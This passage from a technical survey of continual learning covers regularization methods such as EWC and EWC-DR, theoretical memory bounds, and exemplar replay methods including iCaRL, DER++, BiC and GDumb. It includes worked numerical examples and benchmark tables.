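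Preserving old outputs on new images helps on some data. LwF scored 25.57% on CIFAR-100, about three times EWC's score, but only 21.89% on Split MNIST. A likely reason is that photographs of different objects share many features, so new photographs exercise the old outputs more fully than an image of a 2 exercises the outputs for 0 and 1. In the four-class example, keeping A's scores on the images of C and D fixes A's vector at exactly (−1, 0). This preserves the old output, but the model still can't tell A from C. FROMP, which preserves outputs on stored old images, scored 77.38% on Split MNIST. FROMP and LwF differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that the choice of images on which to preserve outputs matters a great deal.

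Comparing classes only at test time avoids the fourth premise, because training doesn't require scoring old images with new outputs. For example, a model can store the average features of each class, computed from that class alone, and assign an image to the class with the nearest average. In the four-point example, the averages are the points themselves, and the model classifies all four correctly. Classes therefore don't have to appear together in training, provided the features keep the information that separates them. The generative classifier applies this principle by training a separate model for each class, and its 46.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 3 points below the accuracy of joint training.

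### Regularization methods since 2025

Part of EWC's failure comes from how it measures a weight's importance. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, point out that this measure depends on the derivative of the loss, which is close to zero once the network is confident. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the derivative for its score is −0.01, and its square is 0.0001. EWC therefore protects a task less as the network learns it better. Van de Ven and colleagues instead averaged the squared derivative over the possible labels, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. This gives 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which is larger but also shrinks toward zero as confidence grows.

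Their correction, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every score when computing importance. With two classes, the correct class's probability becomes 0.01 and the squared derivative becomes 0.98. EWC-DR therefore strongly protects the weights behind confident, correct answers. Liu and Chang compared it with EWC, SI and memory aware synapses (MAS), which measures how strongly the network's outputs react to each weight. None of the methods stored exemplars, and all the networks were trained from scratch. The table gives final accuracy over all 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

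| Order of classes | EWC | SI | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal tasks | 17.80% | 13.10% | 29.45% | 46.89% |
| 10 equal tasks | 10.62% | 9.91% | 23.41% | 29.41% |
| 20 equal tasks | 5.48% | 7.98% | 13.24% | 18.00% |
| 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 11.53% | 11.33% | 29.09% | 44.88% |

These results show that weight penalties do not always fail completely in class-incremental learning. They also fit Lesort and colleagues' argument, since accuracy drops steeply as more of the classes have to be learned apart. With ten tasks, EWC-DR's 29.41% is well below the 41.01% that plain replay reached in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, although the two set-ups may differ in other respects. The last row could mislead, because a network that learned the first 50 classes with 80% accuracy and then stopped learning would still score 40%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph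 collection, the same kind of schedule gave EWC-DR 58.94% and EWC 5.76%. A network that knew only the first 50 classes could not have scored above 50%, so EWC-DR must have learned some of the later ones.

EWC-DR also helped a pre-trained model that handles images and text. After four tasks in sequence, the model's average accuracy was 52.59% with EWC-DR and 42.99% with EWC, though it learned each new task equally well with either method. It still forgot heavily, and its accuracy on the first task, answering questions about pictures, fell from 67.72% to 33.61%.

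With pre-trained models, a simpler penalty may be enough. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) disputed the common view that weight penalties fail in class-incremental learning without replay. It combined them with training the network to imitate the old network's outputs, and found that a plain penalty with equal stiffness for every weight beat EWC when the model was pre-trained. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found the reverse on Permuted MNIST. The weights of a pre-trained network probably need to change much less to learn a new task, so uniform stiffness hinders learning less. Applied to the attention layers of a vision transformer, the plain penalty also beat the prompt-based methods of the time on ImageNet-R, a collection of unusual renderings of familiar objects.

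*Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) makes EWC more efficient for such models. The method represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries to train. EWC's penalty restrains this product during training, and the method then adds the product to the original weights. After each task, it keeps only the current weights and one accumulated record of each weight's importance, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

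Long sequences remain difficult because each task adds its own penalties for changing the weights. *Affect and Effect* (2026) studied models that recognize emotions from recordings of brain activity and must adapt to one person after another. As penalties from EWC, SI and MAS accumulated, the weights became almost frozen and the models learned almost nothing from new people. Letting old penalties fade slows this down but doesn't stop it. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of vision models that learn from unlabeled images, concludes that weight penalties sometimes improve retention but leave models poor at learning new tasks. In the large-scale studies it covers, where models learn from images together with other kinds of data, EWC and SI serve mostly as baselines and do worse than the alternatives.

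## Theoretical bounds on how much must be remembered

EWC stores a few numbers per weight between tasks, while replay methods store old images. Theorists have asked how much information a learner must store, in any form, to keep solving every task it has seen. The amount depends heavily on which tasks could come next.

### Keeping every candidate that could still be right

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD*, set a performance requirement for each task, such as an error of at most 5%. The parameter values that meet it form the task's acceptable set. After several tasks, the learner's parameters must lie in the intersection of these sets. The learner can also keep other information, such as EWC's importance values or a buffer of exemplars.

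Storing only the current parameters may not be enough, because they may fail the next task. The learner must then find values that pass both the old tasks and the new one, without the old data. In the two-weight example, a learner at (0.5, 0.5) must have stored enough information to determine that (−1, 2) also passes task A.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, numbered 1 to 1,000, and the models that fit each task form an unbroken range. If models 200 to 700 fit the first task and models 450 to 900 fit the second, then models 450 to 700 fit both. The models that fit every task so far always form a single range, so the learner needs to store only its two ends. Each end takes 10 bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, so 20 bits are enough after any number of tasks.

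If a task can instead accept any subset of the candidates, the survivors can be any of 2^1000 subsets, and recording which one takes 1,000 bits, or one per candidate. With the same number of candidates, the learner needs 50 times as much memory because the tasks no longer share a structure it can exploit.

Knoblauch and colleagues define perfect memory in terms of such candidates. They treat two parameter values as equivalent if no possible task accepts one and rejects the other. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct, from what it has stored, at least one value from every equivalent group that is still acceptable, and no values that earlier tasks ruled out. If no task could separate candidate 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, 500 bits would be enough. With ranges, 20 bits are enough. Perfect memory therefore means remembering which solutions remain, which may take far less space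 than the training data.

They prove that a learner that never fails must have perfect memory if, for each group of equivalent candidates, some possible task accepts only that group. Suppose the learner has lost track of whether candidate 437 survives, and the next task accepts only 437. The learner can't tell whether any solution is left. A more general version allows several tasks together to isolate a group, but it requires that every candidate the learner can reconstruct be acceptable and that a candidate it has dropped never return.

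This argument requires the learner to notice when no common solution exists. If one is guaranteed to exist, the learner may need less memory, but the saving is tiny when tasks can accept any subset of the candidates. Any two different sets of 500 surviving candidates each contain one that the other lacks. If the next task accepts only those two candidates, the right answer depends on which set survived. The learner must therefore distinguish all the possible sets of 500, which takes at least 995 bits. But if every task accepted the candidates from 1 up to some limit, the learner could always choose candidate 1 and would need no memory.

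Storing one bit per candidate is infeasible for a real network. The Split MNIST network, with 478,410 weights at 32 bits each, has about 2^(15.3 million) possible settings. However, the training data determine which settings pass, so no learner needs to store more than the data. All 60,000 MNIST training images take 47 million bytes.

### What the NP-hardness result covers

Knoblauch and colleagues also conclude that never forgetting is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Researchers generally believe that no fast algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem. The theorem requires that the acceptable sets, or their intersections, include every polytope or every tropical hypersurface. A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a cube. A tropical hypersurface is the set of points where two or more of a given list of linear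 functions tie for the lowest value.

Their main illustration is a linear model whose predictions must all be within a fixed distance of their targets. Each training example adds two flat boundaries to the acceptable set, which is therefore a polytope. This case is easy because linear programming can find a point in the polytope in polynomial time. For the hardness of polytopes, they cite Tiwary's *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*, which proves that listing all the corners or sides of an intersection can be NP-hard, but a learner has to find only one point in the intersection.

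The tropical half of the theorem has better support. Theobald proves in *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* that deciding whether tropical hypersurfaces have a point in common is NP-complete when the number of hypersurfaces is not fixed. The proof encodes a logic problem as a set of hypersurfaces, some of which force each coordinate to be 0 or 1 while others represent the problem's conditions. For any fixed number of hypersurfaces, the question can be decided in polynomial time.

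Where finding a common solution to the tasks is NP-hard, it remains so even with all the data available at once. NP-hardness therefore can't explain why joint training does so much better than sequential training.

In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) assume that the tasks share a solution and argue that this avoids the NP-hardness. In the tropical case, the assumption alone isn't enough. If a fast method could find a solution whenever one existed, we could run it on any problem and check its answer, so it would also solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether one exists. In linear regression, the search is easy because the acceptable sets have a simple shape.

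For linear regression, Peng and colleagues give a method that never forgets. It stores one solution and a list of the directions in which the weights can move without changing any old prediction. This is how the two-weight model reached (−1, 2) without replay. The list never gets longer, but with 1,000 weights it can start with as many as 999 directions of 1,000 numbers each, which is about the size of 1,000 exemplars.

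Peng and colleagues agree that the learner must keep the whole set of shared solutions or equivalent information, such as old data, a list of directions or, for some linear classifiers, running totals. Knoblauch and colleagues go further and argue that the need for perfect memory explains why replay outperforms regularization. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it applies equally to every form of stored information. EWC with the full importance matrix solves the two-weight example without exemplars, whereas a small buffer can miss most of what matters about a task. Later papers often omit these qualifications. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (2025), for example, cites the need for perfect memory without mentioning its conditions.

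### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) quantifies the memory needed by a learner that goes through the tasks once. The learner can draw unlimited examples from the current task but can carry only a limited number of bits to the next, and its final model must fit within the same limit. All labels are 0 or 1, and some rule from a known class fits every task perfectly. The model must do well on each task without being told which task an input belongs to.

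They prove that, for some classes of rules, the learner needs memory of at least the order of kdb/ε bits:

- k is the number of tasks before the last one.
- d measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is proportional to the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 if x is at least some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.
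- b is the number of bits needed to write down one input.
- ε is the highest error allowed on any task.

Each input takes b bits, so the bound is the memory needed to store kd/ε inputs. With ten tasks, d = 20 and an allowed error of 1%, that is 20,000 inputs, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Storing examples comes close to this minimum, because about d/ε examples are enough to learn one task. A rule that fits all the tasks takes only about db bits to write down, but the learner needs far more memory than that because it can't yet tell which rule will fit the later tasks.

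The proof treats learning as a communication problem among three people. Alice has the first k tasks, Bob has the last one and Charlie has a test input. Alice trains the learner on her tasks and sends its memory to Bob, who trains it on his task and sends the updated memory to Charlie. Charlie uses it to classify the input. The messages are the learner's memory, so if solving the problem requires a long message, every learner must have a large memory.

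The proof would fail with only two people. Alice could send Bob a single rule that fits her tasks, using about db bits, and Bob could follow it except on inputs from his own task, whose labels he knows. Charlie, the third person, has only the memory to work from, like a real learner that no longer has the last task's data at test time.

Chen and colleagues first explain the proof with a simpler problem that has short inputs and a small constant allowed error. There are k blocks with d cells each, and each cell has kd possible values. Alice's task i contains one randomly chosen value from each cell in block i, all labeled 1. Bob's task contains half the values from each cell in one random block, all labeled 0 and none of them Alice's. Charlie gets a value from a cell in that block and must decide whether it is Alice's or one of Bob's. With k = 10 and d = 10, there are 100 cells with 100 possible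 values each. Alice has one value in every cell, and Bob has 50 in each of ten cells.

Alice doesn't know which cell Charlie's value will come from. If her message is much shorter than kd bits, it contains almost no information about a typical cell. Bob then can't work out which value is hers, so he has to describe his own half of the values, which takes on the order of kd bits. So at least one of the two messages must be that long.

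The full proof replaces Alice's single values with lines in a grid. This introduces the factor b, because describing a line well enough takes many more bits. Each of Alice's tasks also covers about 1/(100ε) blocks instead of one, which introduces the factor 1/ε. An error of ε over the whole task then allows an error of at most about 1% in any one block.

If Charlie knew which task his input came from, he wouldn't need a message, because the label is 1 for every earlier task and 0 for the last. Memory is needed only to work out whether an input belongs to the last task. This is part of identifying the task, which Kim and colleagues separated from choosing a label within it.

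This problem is domain-incremental, because all the tasks use the labels 0 and 1, but the bound also applies to class-incremental learning. If we make each task a separate class, a model that predicts the correct class also answers Charlie's question, so it needs at least as much memory. The task-incremental version needs almost no memory. More generally, a task-incremental learner can store a separate rule for each task, which takes about kdb bits. This still grows with the number of tasks, but it avoids the factor of 1/ε, which is 100 for an allowed error of 1%.

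Chen and colleagues suggest that a learner essentially needs a new model for each task. Their bound is on total memory, including the network's weights, so it doesn't require the network to grow. The Split MNIST network has 15.3 million bits of weights before training. On the hardest sequences, any fixed memory eventually runs out, but a network that starts large enough can handle a known number of tasks. Exemplars and extra parameters count equally toward the total, bit for bit, so the bound gives no reason to prefer either.

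### Going through the tasks again

The memory requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through all the tasks several times. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that trains a simple rule in each pass, using a small sample weighted toward the inputs that earlier rules got wrong. After the last pass, it combines the rules by voting. The learner doesn't have to store a weight for every input, because it can recompute the weights from the stored rules.

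With c passes, this takes about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 tasks and an allowed error of 1%, k/ε is 10,000, so the factor multiplying db is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. With 37 passes, the memory needed is close to that for a single task. The vote is essential to this reduction, because a learner that must return a single rule from the original class still needs roughly kdb/(c³ε) bits in the worst case, and so needs many more passes to achieve the same reduction.

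Chen and colleagues see this as encouraging for replay, but their algorithm draws fresh examples from the real tasks on every pass. The contents of a replay buffer count toward the memory limit, so rereading a small buffer is not equivalent to another pass. The result applies more directly to a robot that keeps returning to the same rooms, or to a company that stores its old data in a cheap archive and limits only the learner's working memory.

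Evron and colleagues showed that repeating tasks can by itself shrink forgetting toward zero in linear models whose tasks share a solution. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* shows that if the tasks return in random order, forgetting after n rounds of training is at most proportional to 1/n^(1/4), regardless of the number of weights. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds, but the model stores nothing except its current weights.

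### When replay helps and when it increases forgetting

These bounds concern the worst cases, and ordinary tasks are often much easier. Van de Ven and colleagues argue in their 2024 chapter that a little replay can be enough because learning something usually takes more data than retaining it. *Neural Succession* (2026) tested 20 changes from one task to another, with buffers of up to 1,000 examples. Forgetting fell as the buffer grew in all 20. Each met the paper's 10% criterion with 325 examples or fewer, and the median was 100. The first 25 examples helped most where forgetting without replay was worst, partly because there was more forgetting to reduce.

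However, adding examples to a buffer can increase forgetting. In *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting*, Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen even in linear regression with perfect labels and a solution common to all tasks. For example, suppose the first task has inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.2, 1), both with target 0, and the weights start at zero, so the model already fits them. The second task has one input, (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Training moves the weights to the closest point that fits the second task and any replayed examples.

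| Replayed from the first task | Final weights | Total squared error on the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First example | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second example | (−2, −1, 1) | 4 |
| Both examples | (0, −5, 1) | 0 |

Without replay, the model gets only the second example wrong. Replaying that example corrects the prediction by changing the first two weights, but this makes the prediction on the first example wrong. Since the buffer doesn't contain the first example, nothing prevents this. A buffer with one randomly chosen example would give an average error of 2.5, compared with 1 without a buffer.

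Mahdaviyeh and colleagues extend the idea to long sequences in which almost every task includes the example that replay damages. Average forgetting shrinks in proportion to one over the number of tasks without replay, but replaying one badly chosen exemplar keeps it from approaching zero. They also prove that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. This can happen even if the number of replayed examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

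Replay can increase forgetting because it changes the angle between tasks. It reduces the directions in which the weights can move while learning the new task. If the two tasks' free directions were almost parallel, this can push the angle between them toward 45 degrees, where forgetting is worst. Replay can't do harm if there was no forgetting without it. For two tasks, it also does no harm on average over random true solutions when the smallest angle between their free directions is at least 45 degrees.

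Replay can also increase forgetting in a neural network learning digits. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained one to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, and replay consistently helped. When the first task was 0 against 6 and the second was 1 against 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more. The harm in this experiment was therefore limited to very small buffers. They suspect that two examples are too few to represent the difference between digits that look as similar as 0 and 6.

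This kind of harm depends on how the tasks are related. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) studied linear models whose inputs point in random directions, with no structure linking the tasks. According to Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, the paper's formula implies that every extra exemplar reduces forgetting if the same linear function fits all the tasks.

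The timing of replay can also affect how much a model forgets. Most methods mix old and new examples in the same training batches. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) compared this with learning the new task first and then revisiting the old ones in turn. For linear models, revisiting old tasks afterward leads to less forgetting and lower error on new data than mixing does, when the tasks differ enough. A hybrid of the two schedules also outperformed mixing in deep networks on real data.

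Task order matters even when the learner has enough storage to keep all its old data. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) analyzed this case in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* and found that starting with the tasks whose useful patterns stand out most clearly from the noise makes the noisier tasks easier to learn and can help prevent forgetting.

Replay doesn't have to use stored examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) used a model's own generated text as a record of what it had learned, which eliminated forgetting in a small test. The information about the old tasks came from the model's weights, which count as memory in Chen and colleagues' bound. How much the model forgot also depended on its capacity, the amount of data, and the learning rates in the original and later training.

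## Replay of stored exemplars and its costs

The simplest form of replay, usually called experience replay, adds a random batch from the buffer to each batch of new examples during sequential training. A storage rule then determines which of the new examples enter the buffer. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) took a single gradient step on each combined batch of 10 new and 10 old examples.

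They tested this on task-incremental benchmarks, with one pass through the data. On CIFAR-100 in groups of five classes, replay with one stored example per class was about 15 points more accurate than EWC and plain sequential training. With 13 examples per class, the gain was about 28 points. Replay was also more accurate than A-GEM, which uses the same exemplars only to block harmful updates. The difference was 1.7 points with one example per class and more than 5 points with 13.

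### How replay compares old and new classes

Unlike regularization, replay compares old and new classes during training. It puts images of both in the same batch, so the loss rises whenever an image of an old class scores too high for a new one.

In the four-image example with the old weights protected, the vectors for A and C were both (−1, 0) after task two. The images of A and C therefore each scored 1 for both classes, and the softmax gave each class a probability of 0.44 on either image. If A's image is in the buffer, one gradient step of size 0.5 on the summed loss of the two images changes A's vector to (−1.06, 0.5) and C's to (−1.06, −0.5). A's image then scores 1.56 for A and 0.56 for C, and C's image scores 0.56 for A and 1.56 for C. The scores for A and C now depend on the second feature, which separates the tasks.

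### iCaRL step by step

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, combined replay with imitation of the old network's outputs and a different way of classifying. Their method has a fixed budget of K exemplars, which was 2,000 for CIFAR-100. When new classes arrive, it works as follows:

1. Put the new images and all the exemplars into one training set, run the current network on it, and record the outputs for the old classes.
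2. Add outputs for the new classes and train the whole network on the combined loss.
3. Cut the number of exemplars for each old class to K/t, where t is the number of classes seen so far.
4. Choose K/t exemplars for each new class.

The quota is therefore 200 exemplars per class after ten classes and 20 after a hundred.

The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A class with network output g, between 0 and 1, and target τ adds −τ·log g − (1 − τ)·log(1 − g) to the loss. For a new class, the target is 1 if the image belongs to it and 0 if not. For an old class, the target is the output recorded in step 1.

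Suppose the old classes are cat and dog and the new ones are cow and horse. If the old network gave a stored picture of a cat 0.9 for cat and 0.2 for dog, the picture's targets for cat, dog, cow and horse are 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0. The two zeros supply the missing comparison between old and new classes by training the network not to call this cat a cow or a horse. A new picture of a cow might have the targets 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 0. Learning without Forgetting can provide the cow's targets but not the cat's, because it stores no pictures of cats.

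iCaRL chooses exemplars with a procedure called herding. It picks images one at a time, always taking the one that brings the average features of the chosen images closest to the average of the whole class. Suppose a class has four images with a single feature each, with values 0, 3, 4 and 9, so the class average is 4. Herding picks 4 first. It then picks 3, because the average of 4 and 3 is 3.5, while adding 0 or 9 instead would give 2 or 6.5. The third pick is 9, even though it is the image farthest from the class average, because it balances the others and gives an average of 5.33, whereas 0 would give 2.33.

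iCaRL keeps each class's exemplars in the order it picked them, so it can shrink a class's quota without the original training data by deleting exemplars from the end of the list. Those that remain still approximate the class average well.

To classify an image, iCaRL averages the features of each class's exemplars and picks the class whose average is nearest to the image's features. It doesn't use the head, because the head's weights for an old class may no longer suit the features after training changes the backbone. The averages adapt to these changes because iCaRL recomputes them by running the stored images through the current backbone.

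Rebuffi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy averaged over all stages.

| Version | 2 classes per stage | 10 classes per stage | 50 classes per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iCaRL | 57.0% | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Classifying with the head | 36.6% | 59.3% | 68.2% |
| Without imitation | 57.6% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
| Without either (plain replay) | 57.0% | 58.1% | 61.5% |
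| Imitation without exemplars | 11.7% | 44.4% | 64.5% |

With two classes per stage, plain replay did as well as the full method, while imitation without exemplars nearly failed. With two stages of 50 classes each, imitation alone did better than plain replay. Exemplars therefore mattered most when the network learned the classes in many small groups, which leaves more comparisons between classes missing.

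### Choosing how many exemplars to keep, and which

A fixed total number of exemplars, as in iCaRL, uses all the available space from the start and never exceeds it, but each class's share shrinks as new classes arrive. It also limits the number of classes, since every class needs at least one exemplar. With a fixed number per class, old classes keep their exemplars, but the buffer grows with every new class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a total of 2,000 and a quota of 20 per class give the same buffer size after the last stage.

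Selecting exemplars carefully may not help much. When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced iCaRL's exemplar averages with averages over all the training images, its average accuracy with ten classes per stage rose only from 64.1% to 64.5%. Earlier studies cited in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar, 2026) found that choosing the same number of images at random from each class works about as well as herding.

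Reservoir sampling instead gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. To see why, suppose the buffer has M slots and each of the first n examples is in it with probability M/n. The next example enters with probability M/(n + 1) and, if it enters, replaces a random exemplar, so each stored exemplar survives this step with probability n/(n + 1). Each earlier example is then in the buffer with probability M/n × n/(n + 1) = M/(n + 1), the same as the new one.

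Reservoir sampling gives every example an equal chance of being stored, but it can leave some classes with no exemplars. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, the chance that a given class has none is about (84/85)^85, or 37%. With three slots per class, it is 5%. Consistent with this, Chaudhry and colleagues found that reservoir sampling worked best overall, but rules that reserve space for each class did better with fewer than three exemplars per class. With one per class on CIFAR-100, reservoir sampling was 3.5 points behind the best of these rules. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest starting with reservoir sampling and reserving space once a class is close to disappearing from memory.

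### Storing outputs with the images

An exemplar's label names only its class, whereas the network's scores also show which other classes the image resembles. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed storing those scores. Their method, dark experience replay, saves each exemplar x with the list of scores z that the network gave it when it entered the buffer. The loss is

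L = L_new + α · ‖z − h(x)‖², averaged over a batch of exemplars

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, h(x) is the list of scores the network gives x now, and α sets the weight of the second term. Unlike iCaRL, the method doesn't need to know when a task ends, because it records scores throughout training. The recorded scores may then come from a network that was still learning, or one biased toward a recent task. A second version, DER++, guards against this by also storing the label and adding an ordinary classification loss on the exemplars.

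The table shows final class-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-10 in five tasks and Tiny ImageNet in ten. Joint training reached 92.20% and 59.99%.

| Exemplars | CIFAR-10, plain replay | CIFAR-10, DER++ | Tiny ImageNet, plain replay | Tiny ImageNet, DER++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44.79% | 64.88% | 8.49% | 10.96% |
| 500 | 57.74% | 72.70% | 9.99% | 19.38% |
| 5,120 | 82.47% | 85.24% | 27.40% | 39.02% |

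On CIFAR-10, the stored scores helped most when exemplars were scarce. They made little difference when the network was told which task an image belonged to. In that setting, with 200 exemplars, plain replay reached 91.19% and DER++ reached 91.92%. This suggests that the scores mainly help in comparing classes from different tasks. On Tiny ImageNet with 200 exemplars, or one per class, plain replay scored barely higher than sequential training, which reached 7.92%.

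### The bias toward recent classes

Replay brings old classes back into training, but usually with few images per class. In the last of five stages on CIFAR-100, a buffer of 2,000 exemplars holds 25 images for each of the 80 old classes, while each of the 20 new classes has 500. If all the images go into one training set, a new class appears 20 times as often as an old one. Filling half of each batch from the buffer lowers this ratio to four. The imbalance remains because 80 old classes share one half of the batch and only 20 new classes share the other.

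In *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) counted the resulting errors on five such stages. After the last stage, a network trained with replay correctly classified 84% of test images from the new classes but only 33% of those from the old classes. It misclassified 5,360 images from the old classes, assigning 4,027 of them (75%) to one of the 20 new classes.

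Imitating the old network's outputs didn't correct this bias. It reduced the number of old images assigned to the wrong old class from 1,333 to 1,012, but raised the number assigned to new classes from 4,027 to 4,314. Zhao and colleagues explain that the imitation loss compares only the old classes with one another, so it can stay low even if a new class scores higher than all of them. At the next stage, the new network imitates the biased one, so the bias can build up. Something similar may explain why iCaRL did so badly when it classified with the head after 50 small stages, although iCaRL's loss has a different form.

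In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) traced much of the bias to the head. They trained a network in five stages, froze its backbone and retrained only the head on all the data, which raised final accuracy by about 20 points. The remaining gap to joint training must come from the backbone.

The remedy, BiC, fits just two numbers because it can't use all the data. It replaces each new class's score s with αs + β and leaves the old classes' scores unchanged. It learns α and β from a small balanced set of images held out from training. On CIFAR-100, this set uses a tenth of the exemplars. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 20,000 exemplars, BiC finished 26.5 points ahead of iCaRL.

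Zhao and colleagues found an even simpler correction that needs no held-out images. They noticed that the head's weight vectors were much longer for new classes than for old ones, which tends to make the new classes' scores larger. After training, they multiply the new vectors by the average length of the old ones divided by the average length of the new ones. If the old average is 2 and the new average is 3, a new class's score of 3.6 becomes 2.4 and falls below an old class's score of 3.

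According to *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), the correction becomes unreliable when only a few classes arrive, because the average then depends on only a few vectors. The variance of the average is ten times as large with two new classes as with 20. The paper's method therefore applies only part of the correction when few classes arrive.

### Training on the buffer alone

If stored exemplars account for most of a method's accuracy, a network trained only on the buffer might do as well as one trained on the whole stream. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) tested this. Its method fills the buffer with a balanced selection of examples and otherwise ignores the stream. When someone needs predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the buffer.

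On CIFAR-10, with one pass through the data and 1,000 exemplars, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy, while the best replay method it was compared with reached 49.3%. GDumb trained only on its stored exemplars, whereas the other methods trained on every image in the stream. Those methods may have reduced forgetting relative to sequential training, but they gained little from the images they didn't store. Part of GDumb's lead may come from its training recipe, which included pasting patches of one image into another.

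The result was different when methods could train on each task many times. With 2,000 exemplars on CIFAR-100, GDumb finished at 24.1% accuracy, iCaRL at 42.9% and BiC at 46.9%, so iCaRL and BiC kept something useful that wasn't in the buffer. But when the network started with 50 classes and learned the rest one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4%, well above BiC's 47.1% and iCaRL's 44.2%. A method's lead on one schedule is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

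*Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) compared GDumb with replay plus BiC's correction on CIFAR-100 in ten stages. With 500 exemplars, GDumb reached 23.79% and corrected replay 42.46%. With 2,000, GDumb reached 48.74% and corrected replay 54.68%. GDumb's 48.74% is twice what Prabhu and colleagues had reported for that buffer size, so the set-ups must differ considerably. Within this comparison, though, the advantage of using the stream shrank as the buffer grew.

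*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb isn't a valid continual learning method because it retrains from scratch instead of adapting, but GDumb is still just as useful as a reference point. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) adds another reference point for learning in a single pass. It found that random features computed from the raw pixels consistently outperformed the features that deep networks had learned from the stream.

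### Storage

Twenty exemplars for each of 100 CIFAR classes take 6.1 MB, at 3,072 bytes per uncompressed image. These exemplars make up 4% of the 50,000 training images. An ImageNet image at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes, at three bytes per pixel. Twenty exemplars for each of 1,000 classes take about 3 GB, although they make up only 1.6% of the training images. Compression would make the files much smaller.

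Storing scores adds four bytes per class to every exemplar. For CIFAR with 100 classes, this adds 400 bytes per exemplar and enlarges the buffer by 13%. For ImageNet with 1,000 classes, it adds 4,000 bytes, which is less than 3% of the image's size.

Halving the height and width of an image cuts its size to a quarter, so the same space can hold four times as many images. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) found that, with GDumb and a fixed amount of storage, many heavily shrunken images gave higher final accuracy than fewer full-size ones. Counting exemplars is therefore a poor way to compare the storage of two methods.

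### Computing time

One unit is the work of training on one stage's new data, with the same number of passes at every stage. If half of every batch comes from the buffer, each stage after the first takes two units. iCaRL instead adds the exemplars to the training set, so a CIFAR-100 stage with 5,000 new images and 2,000 old ones takes 1.4 units. The table shows the total work over ten equal stages.

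| Training at each stage | Total units |
|---|---|
| Buffer of 2,000 only | 4 |
| New data only | 10 |
| New data plus 2,000 exemplars | 13.6 |
| Equal parts old and new | 19 |
| All data so far, from scratch | 55 |

The last figure is 1 + 2 + … + 10. The gap widens with more stages, because the training needed for a replay stage doesn't depend on how many came before. Over a hundred stages, replay with equal parts new and stored data takes 199 units, and full retraining takes 5,050. In practice, replay may also take less than twice as long as sequential training. Chaudhry and colleagues found the extra time negligible, since a modern graphics processor can handle 20 small images almost as fast as 10.

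More elaborate replay methods can lose this advantage. On CIFAR-10, Buzzega and colleagues needed about 2.5 hours for dark experience replay and 300 hours for MER, which adjusts the weight updates so that old and new examples interfere less.

### Overfitting to the exemplars

Replay trains the network on a few old images many times. If a stage has 2,000 exemplars and 5,000 new images, and each batch is half exemplars and half new images, the network trains on each exemplar 2.5 times for every pass through the new data. iCaRL makes 70 passes per stage, which would mean 175 repetitions of each exemplar, or 1,575 for one that stays in the buffer for nine stages. The network can learn to recognize these particular images without recognizing others of the same class. This overfitting results in high accuracy on the exemplars and low accuracy on the old classes' test images.

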